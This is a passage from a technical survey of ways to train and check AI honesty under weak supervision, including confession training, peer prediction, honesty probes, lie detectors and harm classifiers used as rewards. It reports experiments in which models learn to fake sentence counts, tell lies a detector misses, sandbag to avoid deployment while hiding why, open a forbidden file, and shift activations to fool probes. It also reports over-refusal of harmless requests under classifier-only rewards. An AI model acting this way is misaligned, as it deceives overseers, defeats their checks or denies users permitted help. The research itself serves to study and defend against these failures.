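An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and one example was a letter that alternates between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length. As training went on, the judge missed more of the answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation. Even a poor judge could confirm the error once a confession had pointed out the miscounted sentence.

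The experiment shows that a model can keep confessing honestly while it learns to cheat. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward, because there was no comparison run with the same task training but without that reward.

### How much confession training adds

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4% across these tests. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A model that breaks its instructions 10% of the time and fails to confess 44% of those violations would also score 4.4%.

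GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before confession training, and the tests gave it reasons to misbehave in its answer but little reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions. An analysis of the model before confession training found no deliberate omissions. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough without making the model more honest.

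Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later training run, and their results fit this reading. When the model had misbehaved, training made it less likely to say it was unsure and more likely to name an instruction it had broken. Confessions changed little when it had behaved well. A separate judge graded these confessions using a specific question for each test, so the gains probably don't come only from learning what the training judge rewarded. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was that a high score would have prevented its deployment.

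A better test of honesty would use a situation in which the model lies in its confession unless it has had confession training.

False denials are a more serious problem. To check the statement "I followed every instruction", the judge has to search the original answer for faults, which is the difficult task that confessions were meant to avoid. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time, while an honest explanation of the tampering would confuse the judge 5% of the time. Then $d$ is 0.99 and $v$ is 0.95, so denial gets more reward on average. Admitting to some trivial fault instead might get even more.

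Extra reward for admitting serious faults would help. In this example, a 5% bonus for an accepted admission is enough to make honesty the better strategy. But a larger bonus could reward a model for inventing serious faults that the judge can't rule out. Developers could also plant known faults and reward the model for reporting them, as long as the honesty carries over to faults they didn't plant.

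Confession training uses a fallible evaluator's feedback on behaviour, so the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to it. The model may learn to say whatever the evaluator will accept. OpenAI's case depends on the hypothesis that honesty is easier to learn than this, so training would favour honesty. The word-count experiment supports the hypothesis for faults that are obvious once someone points them out.

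Confession training also changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot affect the main model's behaviour. The developer still needs a way to tell which reports are honest.

### Correcting one model with another

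Contradictions between two models' predictions can reveal miscalibration even when nobody knows the outcomes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but well-calibrated model to correct a stronger, badly calibrated one.

In their example, the stronger model gives a 10% probability to half of a set of events and 70% to the other half, for an average of 40%. The weaker model gives 50% to every event, and we know it is calibrated, so half of the events must happen. The stronger model's forecasts therefore can't all be right. The smallest correction that makes the average 50% raises them to 20% and 80%.

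This correction improves the Brier score whatever the true frequencies in the two groups are. Call them $a$ and $b$. Raising the first forecast changes its expected penalty by $0.03-0.2a$, and raising the second changes it by $0.15-0.2b$. The average change is

$$0.09-0.1\,(a+b).$$

Since $a$ and $b$ must average 50%, they sum to 1, so the penalty falls by exactly 0.01. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists if and only if the two models contradict each other, meaning that no set of outcomes would make both calibrated.

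The guarantee depends on the weaker model's calibration. If only 40% of the events happen, then $a+b$ is 0.8 and the same correction makes the penalty 0.01 worse. A smaller calibration error does less harm, and the correction still helps if the contradiction between the models is large enough to outweigh the error.

Developers often have a suitable weaker model, because language models tend to be better calibrated before they are trained to follow instructions. Kong and colleagues took three models with about eight billion parameters and used the version of each from before this training to correct the later version's confidence on multiple-choice questions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3, from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral 3 and from 0.253 to 0.134 for Llama 3.1, with no loss of accuracy. For Llama, an ordinary correction fitted on labelled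 answers reduced ECE much further, to 0.036.

The method adjusts a finished model's reports without training the model, so the model has no opportunity to exploit the weaker model's errors. The computation it requires grows with the number of possible reports, which may make it impractical for open-ended answers. Without labels, a developer also has to trust that the weaker model is calibrated on the questions being asked.

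### Peer prediction

A scoring rule can also use another model's answer as the outcome, since anyone can observe it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea, known as peer prediction, to language models. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant who gave $A_s$ receives

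$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

If the expert's probability for $A_t$ rises from 20% to 40%, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If reading $A_s$ doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. The expert receives the logarithmic score for its two forecasts, so it has a reason to make them honestly.

If the expert assumes every answer is sincere, a false answer leads it to a wrong forecast of what the others will say, which the logarithmic score penalises on average. A vague answer gives it less information for the forecast. If all participants and experts start from the same probabilities for everyone's private answers, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected reward.

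This is weaker than the guarantee from a proper scoring rule because other equilibria exist, and some give equal rewards. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well. The method also rewards participants for reporting what they believe, even when they all share a false belief. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, are likely to share many errors.

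The assumption of common starting probabilities is also unrealistic. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium without this assumption if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population, and their disagreements are bounded. A participant gains little from a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar views when the other experts don't share them.

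In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues started with an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. They collected 120,000 pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary judges with 0.135 billion or seven billion parameters worked less well. When ordinary judges evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they did worse than random guessing, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

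The pairs were fixed before this training began, so the model couldn't test new answers against the score as it learned. Reinforcement learning on the same score would be a harder test, because several models trained together might learn to give answers that predict one another without being true.

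## Honesty probes and lie detectors used in training

A model's activations may differ between honest and deceptive answers even when nobody can check whether the answers are true. A developer can then use an honesty probe in place of the missing labels, either to choose which answers to review or as a reward. This kind of training has produced honest models, but also models that lie in more than 85% of their answers and rarely trigger the probe. The outcome depends mostly on conditions the developer can choose.

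### What a probe's score estimates

Let $h$ be a model's activations at one layer at the end of an answer. A logistic probe turns them into the score

$$D(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $w\cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activations. Fitting $w$ and $b$ with logarithmic loss, as is usual for detectors, brings $D(h)$ close to the probability that an answer with activations $h$ is deceptive, among answers like those in the fitting data.

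Bayes' rule splits the corresponding odds into two factors:

$$\frac{D(h)}{1-D(h)}\approx\frac{f_{\text{lie}}(h)}{f_{\text{truth}}(h)}\times\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{truth})}.$$

Here $f_{\text{lie}}(h)$ and $f_{\text{truth}}(h)$ measure how common the activations $h$ are among lies and among truthful answers. Training a policy can change both factors. Suppose half of the fitting data were lies, and the probe correctly assigns a certain kind of answer a 1% chance of being a lie. If the policy starts lying 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the actual chance rises to about 8%, but the probe still outputs 1%.

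A low probe score is a sign of honesty when few lies in the data used to fit the probe received one. It stops being a sign of honesty if the model learns to tell mainly the lies that score low. Training also changes the model's weights, so the same answer may produce different activations than before. Running the probe on an unchanged copy of the original model prevents this change in activations, but the trained model can still learn to prefer lies that score low.

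### A lie detector that labels the training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied using probes to save money on reviewers. A developer has a few expensive reviewers who can recognise lies and many cheap ones who can't and who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. The developer uses the probe to choose which answers to send to the expensive reviewers.

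The experiments used a new dataset, DolusChat, of about 65,000 examples written by leading language models. Each example has some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app's records show that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

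Cundy and Gleave fitted a logistic probe to 5% of the examples, using activations from the model's middle layer at the end of each answer. They then simulated the reviewers' choices on the rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons and a detected lie does so in 12%. They did not use the probe in training after this labelling step.

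They trained versions of Llama with one, three and eight billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO). Under GRPO, a reward model learned from the simulated choices and then scored eight answers that the policy wrote to each prompt. DPO makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more probable relative to the other one, without having the policy try out answers of its own. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

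### What a lie earns

If the detector catches a lie with probability $t$, the lie earns on average

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t .$$

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, which is more than a lie gets on average when $t$, the share of lies the detector catches, is above one third. A detector that catches 65% of lies seems to leave a wide margin, since the average reward for a lie is then only 0.05.

A policy can favor lies that the detector tends to miss, though. Suppose three quarters of the lies in the data are of a kind that the detector catches 80% of the time, and the rest are of a kind that it catches 20% of the time. The detector still catches 65% of the lies overall. Lies of the first kind earn an average reward of −0.4 and lies of the second kind earn 1.4, so a policy that learns the difference does best by telling only the second kind. The detector then catches 20% of the policy's lies, even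 though the detector hasn't changed.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in this direction. Suppose the reference model is truthful 96% of the time, tells the first kind of lie 3% of the time and the second kind 1% of the time, and the reward equals these average payoffs. The best policy under the KL penalty then tells the second kind of lie in 7% of answers when $\beta=0.2$, 36% when $\beta=0.1$ and 97% when $\beta=0.05$. A fairly small change in the penalty can therefore turn a mostly honest policy into one that nearly always lies.

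Random checks do not have this weakness, because they catch every kind of lie equally often. Cundy and Gleave compare how many expensive reviews the two approaches need. With 120,000 answers, half of them lies, a detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers needs about 54,600 reviews, including those used to fit it. The same number of random reviews would catch 45.5% of lies. Lying would then earn a reward of about 0.64, still less than telling the truth. The detector needs far fewer reviews when lies are rare. If only 1% of the answers were lies, it would flag just 1.8% of all answers, while random reviewers would have to check more than a third of them to make lying earn less than the truth. But the detector's protection is less certain once a policy can search for the lies it misses.

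### When the policies became honest

Detector accuracy made the largest difference under GRPO. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the labelling step, the policy usually lied in more than 85% of its answers. When it caught more than 90%, the policy was mostly honest. One policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of the lies lied in 93 of 100 answers, and one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8. The original eight-billion-parameter model lied in about 22% of its answers to these prompts.

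In the run with the 57% detector, an average lie earned 0.29, and truthful answers should have won about 62% of the comparisons. The policy learned to lie anyway, and nearly all its lies scored below the cutoff. The catch-rate calculation predicts this result if the policy can concentrate on the lies the detector misses.

To learn to lie undetected under GRPO, the policy needs a reward model that can distinguish undetected lies from detected ones. A more accurate detector makes this distinction harder to learn because fewer undetected lies remain in the data. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model on the exact payoffs. When the detector caught 70% of lies, this model recognised about 55% of the undetected ones, and the resulting policy lied in about 90% of its answers. When the detector caught 88%, the model recognised about 35%, and the policy lied in about 25% of its answers.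 At a given detector accuracy, the stronger reward model generally led to more lying than the ordinary one because it reproduced the flaw in the labels more accurately.

Under DPO, policies lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detector accuracies. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, without the sudden jump seen under GRPO. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores eight of the policy's own answers to each prompt, so the policy can learn which lies go undetected. DPO gives it little chance to do so because it trains on one fixed pair of answers per prompt. The two methods also use different losses, so this explanation is likely but not established.

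The effect of the KL penalty depended on the detector. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the GRPO policies' answers were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was below 0.05, but the policies became almost entirely honest as the penalty increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. The penalty promoted honesty because the reference model was mostly honest. If the reference model had been deceptive, the penalty would have held back improvement.

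Lowering a detector's cutoff catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. The same probe caught about 68% of lies when its cutoff allowed 0.1% of truthful answers to be flagged, about 91% when it allowed 1%, and more than 99% only when it allowed over 10%. A cutoff of 0.999 caught around 80% of lies, so the detector that caught 57% needed an even stricter one. Its labelling scheme therefore gave 2 points to some lies that the probe had scored at 0.999 or higher. A developer who sets a very strict cutoff to save reviewers' time causes some lies to be rewarded that a looser cutoff would have caught.

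### Larger models and unfamiliar data

A larger model might represent deception more clearly, but a larger reward model might also learn the detector's gaps more quickly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested which effect is stronger by repeating the GRPO experiments with a closely related algorithm on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended up about equally far from its reference model.

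With detectors that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the one-billion-parameter model to 14% for the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, so the lower cutoff used in labelling might have caught some of these. When the detector caught 80% of lies or less, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, but the larger models were also more honest after the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning began, and this offset the effect. The largest model had few runs, and its 14% rate is still high.

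Fitting the detector on one dataset and using it on another caused more problems than scale did. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted detectors on MASK, a dataset in which models come under pressure to lie, and used them on DolusChat, catching 90% of lies meant flagging more than 30% of truthful answers for Qwen models. When the detector for the eight-billion-parameter Llama was fitted on answers from leading models and set to catch a high share of lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers that Llama itself had written. Training with detectors fitted on MASK still produced policies about as honest as training with a DolusChat detector did, especially when the MASK detectors caught at least 90% of lies. The false alarms therefore mainly added work for the expensive reviewers.

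A developer could avoid the cost of reviewing flagged answers by rejecting them all, which gives flagged truthful answers the same −1 as flagged lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the full scheme, with undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of answers when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, however, lying increased again at the highest catch rates, where false alarms become common. Rejecting every flagged answer also rewards low probe scores even among truthful answers, which gives the reward model more information about the detector.

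### Rewarding a model with probe scores

A probe can also supply the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes this way to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, label claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. They then trained two probes on these labels to find factual claims in running text and estimate the probability that each was a hallucination.

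When the second probe flagged a claim, the policy decided in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimated the probability that the response dealt with the hallucination properly. The reward multiplied this estimate, its main component, by the original Gemma model's judgments of whether the response was readable and on topic. The reward probes read the original model's activations as it processed the policy's text, so training couldn't change the activations that a given text produced.

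Hallucinations fell by 58%, according to Gemini, when the system chose the best of 32 proposed responses to each flagged claim. This reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate.
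- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections resolving the flagged claims themselves.

Most of the 58% reduction is therefore not a change in how truthful the model is without monitoring. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it used the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

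The probes also cost far less than the grader they were trained to imitate. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. But Gemini both provided the probes' training labels and evaluated the result. If it systematically labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes may reward such claims and the evaluation would not reveal the error, although the researchers did check samples by hand.

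After training, the researchers tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the policy's. The shares of hallucinations fixed and retracted were essentially the same in both cases. This is good evidence, though from a single run, that the probes still rank responses usefully. It does not test their calibration, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

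### What reading a frozen copy protects

Let $s_\theta(a)$ be the probe's score for response $a$ when it reads the activations of the policy, whose weights are $\theta$. The gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(a)]=\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(a)\big].$$

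The first part changes which responses the policy writes. The second changes the activations the probe reads for a response already written, so it can improve the score without changing the text. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the policy, the score of a given response doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the second part is zero. A developer can also run the probe on the current policy but leave out the second part, treating the score as an ordinary reward. The activations may still drift as a side effect of training, but training doesn't push them directly towards a better score.

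*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements. In one experiment, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model had to reach a target number by arithmetic without opening a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score for the forbidden action from the reward nearly eliminated these attempts in every arrangement, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

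Fel and colleagues measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on permitted actions and its accuracy on forbidden ones. It fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, when training included the second part of the gradient, and was between 0.87 and 0.90 otherwise. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have found the arrangements equally good.

A second experiment trained two smaller models to give less harmful answers. When training included the direct gradient, the original harm probe's AUROC dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the probe served only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Fel and colleagues also tested a loss computed on a frozen copy of the model. Adding a term that trained the activations directly lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 for the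 other, which supports the view that the direct gradient causes most of the decline. They ran each of these settings only once.

Fel and colleagues gave each trained model existing text and applied the original probe to the resulting activations. The results indicate how far training changed the activations for that text, but not whether the trained policy writes new text that the probe misjudges, which is the other way a score can lose its meaning.

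Freezing the copy does not stop the policy from searching for text that scores well, because the copy and its probe together form a fixed function that turns text into a score. After long training on a frozen harm probe, the models' answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use. Prasad and colleagues added the checks for readability and relevance to prevent this. They think it plausible that further training could still lead a policy to exploit the probe.

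### Refitting the probe during training

Instead of freezing the activations, a developer can let them change and keep updating the probe. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models directly through their activations, including the second part of the gradient. They compared probes with fixed weights against probes that they refitted after every update. (Their "frozen" probes have fixed weights but read the changing policy, unlike the probes of Prasad and colleagues, which read a frozen model.)

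With fixed probes, training on harmful requests soon drove the probe loss to zero, but the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were refitted. The model could satisfy the objective with fixed probes by moving its activations across the boundary. Refitting moves the boundary along with the activations, so the model also has to change something else.

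Libon and colleagues also used refitted probes to train Qwen3-14B for honesty, and tested it on 100 MASK questions that press a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer and to 75% with several, without lowering scores on general benchmarks. They used MASK results to select the most honest saved version of each model, so these figures are probably somewhat high, but this selection can't explain a gain as large as 28 points. The answers also remained coherent and relevant, while many answers from the harmfulness runs were garbled.

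Refitting the probe used in training keeps the training signal useful, but it does not keep the original probe working. In the harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues, the original probe's AUROC fell just as far whether or not they had refitted the probe used in training. A developer who wants to monitor the finished model therefore still needs a new probe.

The main dispute is whether a new probe will work after a model has been trained against an old one. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a web discussion that began with a post by Neel Nanda in February 2026, includes the concern that regularly refitting the probe is more dangerous than keeping it fixed. A model can satisfy a fixed probe by moving the information elsewhere, where a new probe could find it. If the developer keeps refitting the probe, training may instead favour activations that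 no simple probe can read.

In the experiments so far, newly fitted linear probes could still detect dishonesty and harmfulness after training. After Libon and colleagues' honesty training, new probes distinguished honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training and 0.88 to 0.89 before. Libon and colleagues note that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) had reported similar results for toxic language. Fel and colleagues continued one harmfulness run for 400 updates. The original probe then had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

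Libon and colleagues refitted their probes each time by passing the same labelled answers through the current model, and they tested new probes on more answers of the same kind. This corrects for changes in the activations, but not for a policy that has started producing kinds of lies missing from the labelled answers.

### Ranking, threshold and calibration

A probe's cutoff can fail even if nobody trains against the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training models on their logic task and never made it part of the reward. In ten models that had learned to call underivable statements derivable, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores of the underivable statements had shifted, so the original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. In models that ended up honest, the same cutoff classified 91% to 99.6% of statements correctly.

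The shifted scores matched the bluffing models' false answers. Someone who used the cutoff to check those answers would have found that the probe and the model mostly agreed, and might have taken this as a sign of honesty. They could have detected the problem from the almost perfect ranking, but only if they had correctly labelled statements to compare.

The table compares how well the original probes still worked in each study. For Fel and colleagues, the ranking figures come from the harmfulness experiment and the cutoff figures from the arithmetic one.

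| How the probe was used | Ranking after training | Original cutoff after training |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the reward; the model learned to bluff (Bottman and Oblomkov) | AUROC 0.92–0.99 | Misclassified 55–98% of underivable statements |
| Labelled the training data; the model learned to lie (Cundy and Gleave) | Many lies still scored well above truthful answers | Missed nearly all lies |
| Gave a reward from a frozen copy (Prasad and colleagues) | Selected responses about equally well on either model's activations | Separate monitoring probes caught 56–61% of hallucinations |
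| Gave a reward, without direct training of the activations (Fel and colleagues) | AUROC 0.84–0.86, from 0.87 | Balanced accuracy 0.87–0.90, from 0.98 |
| Trained the activations directly (Fel and colleagues) | AUROC 0.58–0.64, from 0.87 | Balanced accuracy 0.57, from 0.98 |

In most of these cases, the detector's ranking of answers held up better than its cutoff. For example, a lower cutoff would have caught many of the lies told by Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy, though with more false alarms. It would have worked less well on their DPO policy, whose answers also had raised scores. Because 85% of those answers were truthful, a lower cutoff would have flagged many honest ones.

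Calibration is the most fragile of the three, because it can fail when the frequency of lies changes, even if the activations for each answer stay the same. It failed badly for Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive policy. Most answers below the cutoff were truthful before training, but more than 90% were lies afterwards.

Prasad and colleagues confirmed that their probes were well calibrated on held-out text before training, but their later results are only a loose check on whether the probes stayed calibrated. In the trained model's answers, 85% to 88% of the claims that the monitoring probes scored above 0.7 were hallucinations. For a calibrated probe, this share equals the average score of those claims, which could be anything from 0.7 to 1. A probe that was overconfident about some claims and underconfident about others could produce the same share.

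## Harm classifiers used as rewards

A harm classifier reads only text, so a policy can improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by changing its activations alone, as it can with a probe. The classifier's score $D(a)$ approximates the probability that response $a$ is harmful only when $a$ resembles the responses in its fitting data, but a policy trained against the classifier determines which responses it scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind reward models, points out that a reward model must therefore be reliable on the responses that optimisation produces, as well as fit existing labels.

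Even for familiar kinds of response, a classifier's score depends on how much of its fitting data was harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that doubling the proportion of safe examples led its harm classifier to label some borderline cases safe that it had previously labelled unsafe. Bayes' rule predicts this, as it does for honesty probes. If half of the fitting data is harmful but only 1% of a policy's otherwise similar responses are, a developer who sets the cutoff at 0.05 to block responses with more than a 5% chance of harm will block those with more than about a 0.05% chance.

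### Refusing everything

If the reward is only $1-D(a)$, where $D(a)$ is the classifier's harm score for a response, a refusal gets nearly the maximum reward on every prompt, and a useful answer can do no better. If the developer also adds $u$ for a useful answer and subtracts $k$ for a harmful one, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of harm is below $u/k$. With $u=1$ and $k=20$, this cutoff is 5%. With $u=0$, it is zero, so the policy does best by refusing whenever an answer carries any risk.

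The Qwen team tested this on Qwen3-4B. One reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A second, hybrid reward used a separate model's helpfulness score, but capped it at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for unsafe text. Because the classifier had been used in training, the team evaluated the trained model with a different harm classifier, WildGuard, and with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The table gives results for the mode without visible reasoning.

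| Reward | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Harm classifier only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

A developer who looked only at the two safety columns would choose the model that refuses nearly every test prompt. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the single refusal rate does not separate them. If it covers all the prompts, the model trained on the classifier alone must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. Its score on a competition mathematics test barely changed, so it did not start refusing every kind of request. All the training prompts were harmful, and the model seems to have learned to refuse whatever resembled them.

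Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore needs a separate score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that R2D, an existing training method, made open reasoning models refuse most harmful requests but often many more harmless ones too, while SafeChain, another existing method, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection. The paper combines the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in an F1 score, which treats a refused harmless request as a false alarm. This works only if the test contains enough harmless requests. With 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, a model that refuses everything has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 0.95. With equal numbers of each, its F1 would be 0.67. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this dependence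 on the mix of prompts.

Anthropic's model evaluations measure both harmful responses and over-refusal. The company reported that Claude Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, which a harm score alone would not have shown.

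Developers can also include harmless requests in the training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) used a moderation classifier's score as the reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness score on harmless ones, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. On the harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful reasoning as well as a safe final answer, because a model that never considers harmful interpretations may not learn to tell an ambiguous request from a malicious one. When they applied the sum of these two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. They prevented this by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the final answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models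 of similar size and type that they tested.

Training can also reward safe help with a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward, used for GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and it was considerably more helpful. Its remaining failures were also less severe.

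But rewarding usefulness makes the classifier's mistakes matter more. A policy rewarded only for avoiding harm can simply refuse, but one also rewarded for answering gains most from harmful answers that the classifier wrongly passes. In the Qwen experiment, the two judges agreed almost perfectly about the model that refused, but one rated 14% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe and the other 2%. They disagreed even more about the original model, so training may not have caused the disagreement. Still, a developer can't determine from these judges which rate is right.

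### What a higher score is worth

How much a policy's true quality improves when its score rises depends on the error in the score. Let $V$ be the true quality of a response, such as its safety, and let the score be $U=V+X$, where $X$ is the error. All three are measured relative to their averages over the reference model's responses.

Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Someone who sees only the sum $U=u$ has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. The expected values of $V$ and $X$ are therefore equal, and since they add up to $u$, each is $u/2$. Each point of score gained brings half a point of quality. With unequal variances, the share that goes to quality is

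$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)} .$$

The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score is still always better on average.

The score measures quality less well among the best responses, though. In the equal-variance case, its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all responses but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. These responses are much better than average, but the score ranks them poorly against one another.

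Heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they grow, are much worse. An extremely high score then most likely comes from a huge error on a response of ordinary quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of responses scoring above a cutoff returns to the reference average as the cutoff rises, so the benefit of selection disappears.

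A KL penalty may not help. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference model, and a policy raises this probability to $10/t$. Its average score rises by at least about 10. With $t=1{,}000$, the policy produces such responses 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in a million, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. With $t=100{,}000$, the divergence is only about 0.001, and 99.99% of the responses are unchanged. If the tail fell like $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability to 1 in 100 at $t=1{,}000$ would require a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that under light tails a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the error is also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

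Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. On text from a language model, the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 for a gain of about 0.03 points. This is fairly good evidence of light tails for those models, although the researchers observed only the scores, not the errors themselves.

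### When error and quality are related

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguished a weak form of the law, in which extreme optimisation of a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The 2025 paper defines four cases by what happens as the score cutoff rises.

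| Case | As the cutoff rises | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Quality approaches its maximum, and the score stays correlated with it | Heavy-tailed quality with an independent, light-tailed error |
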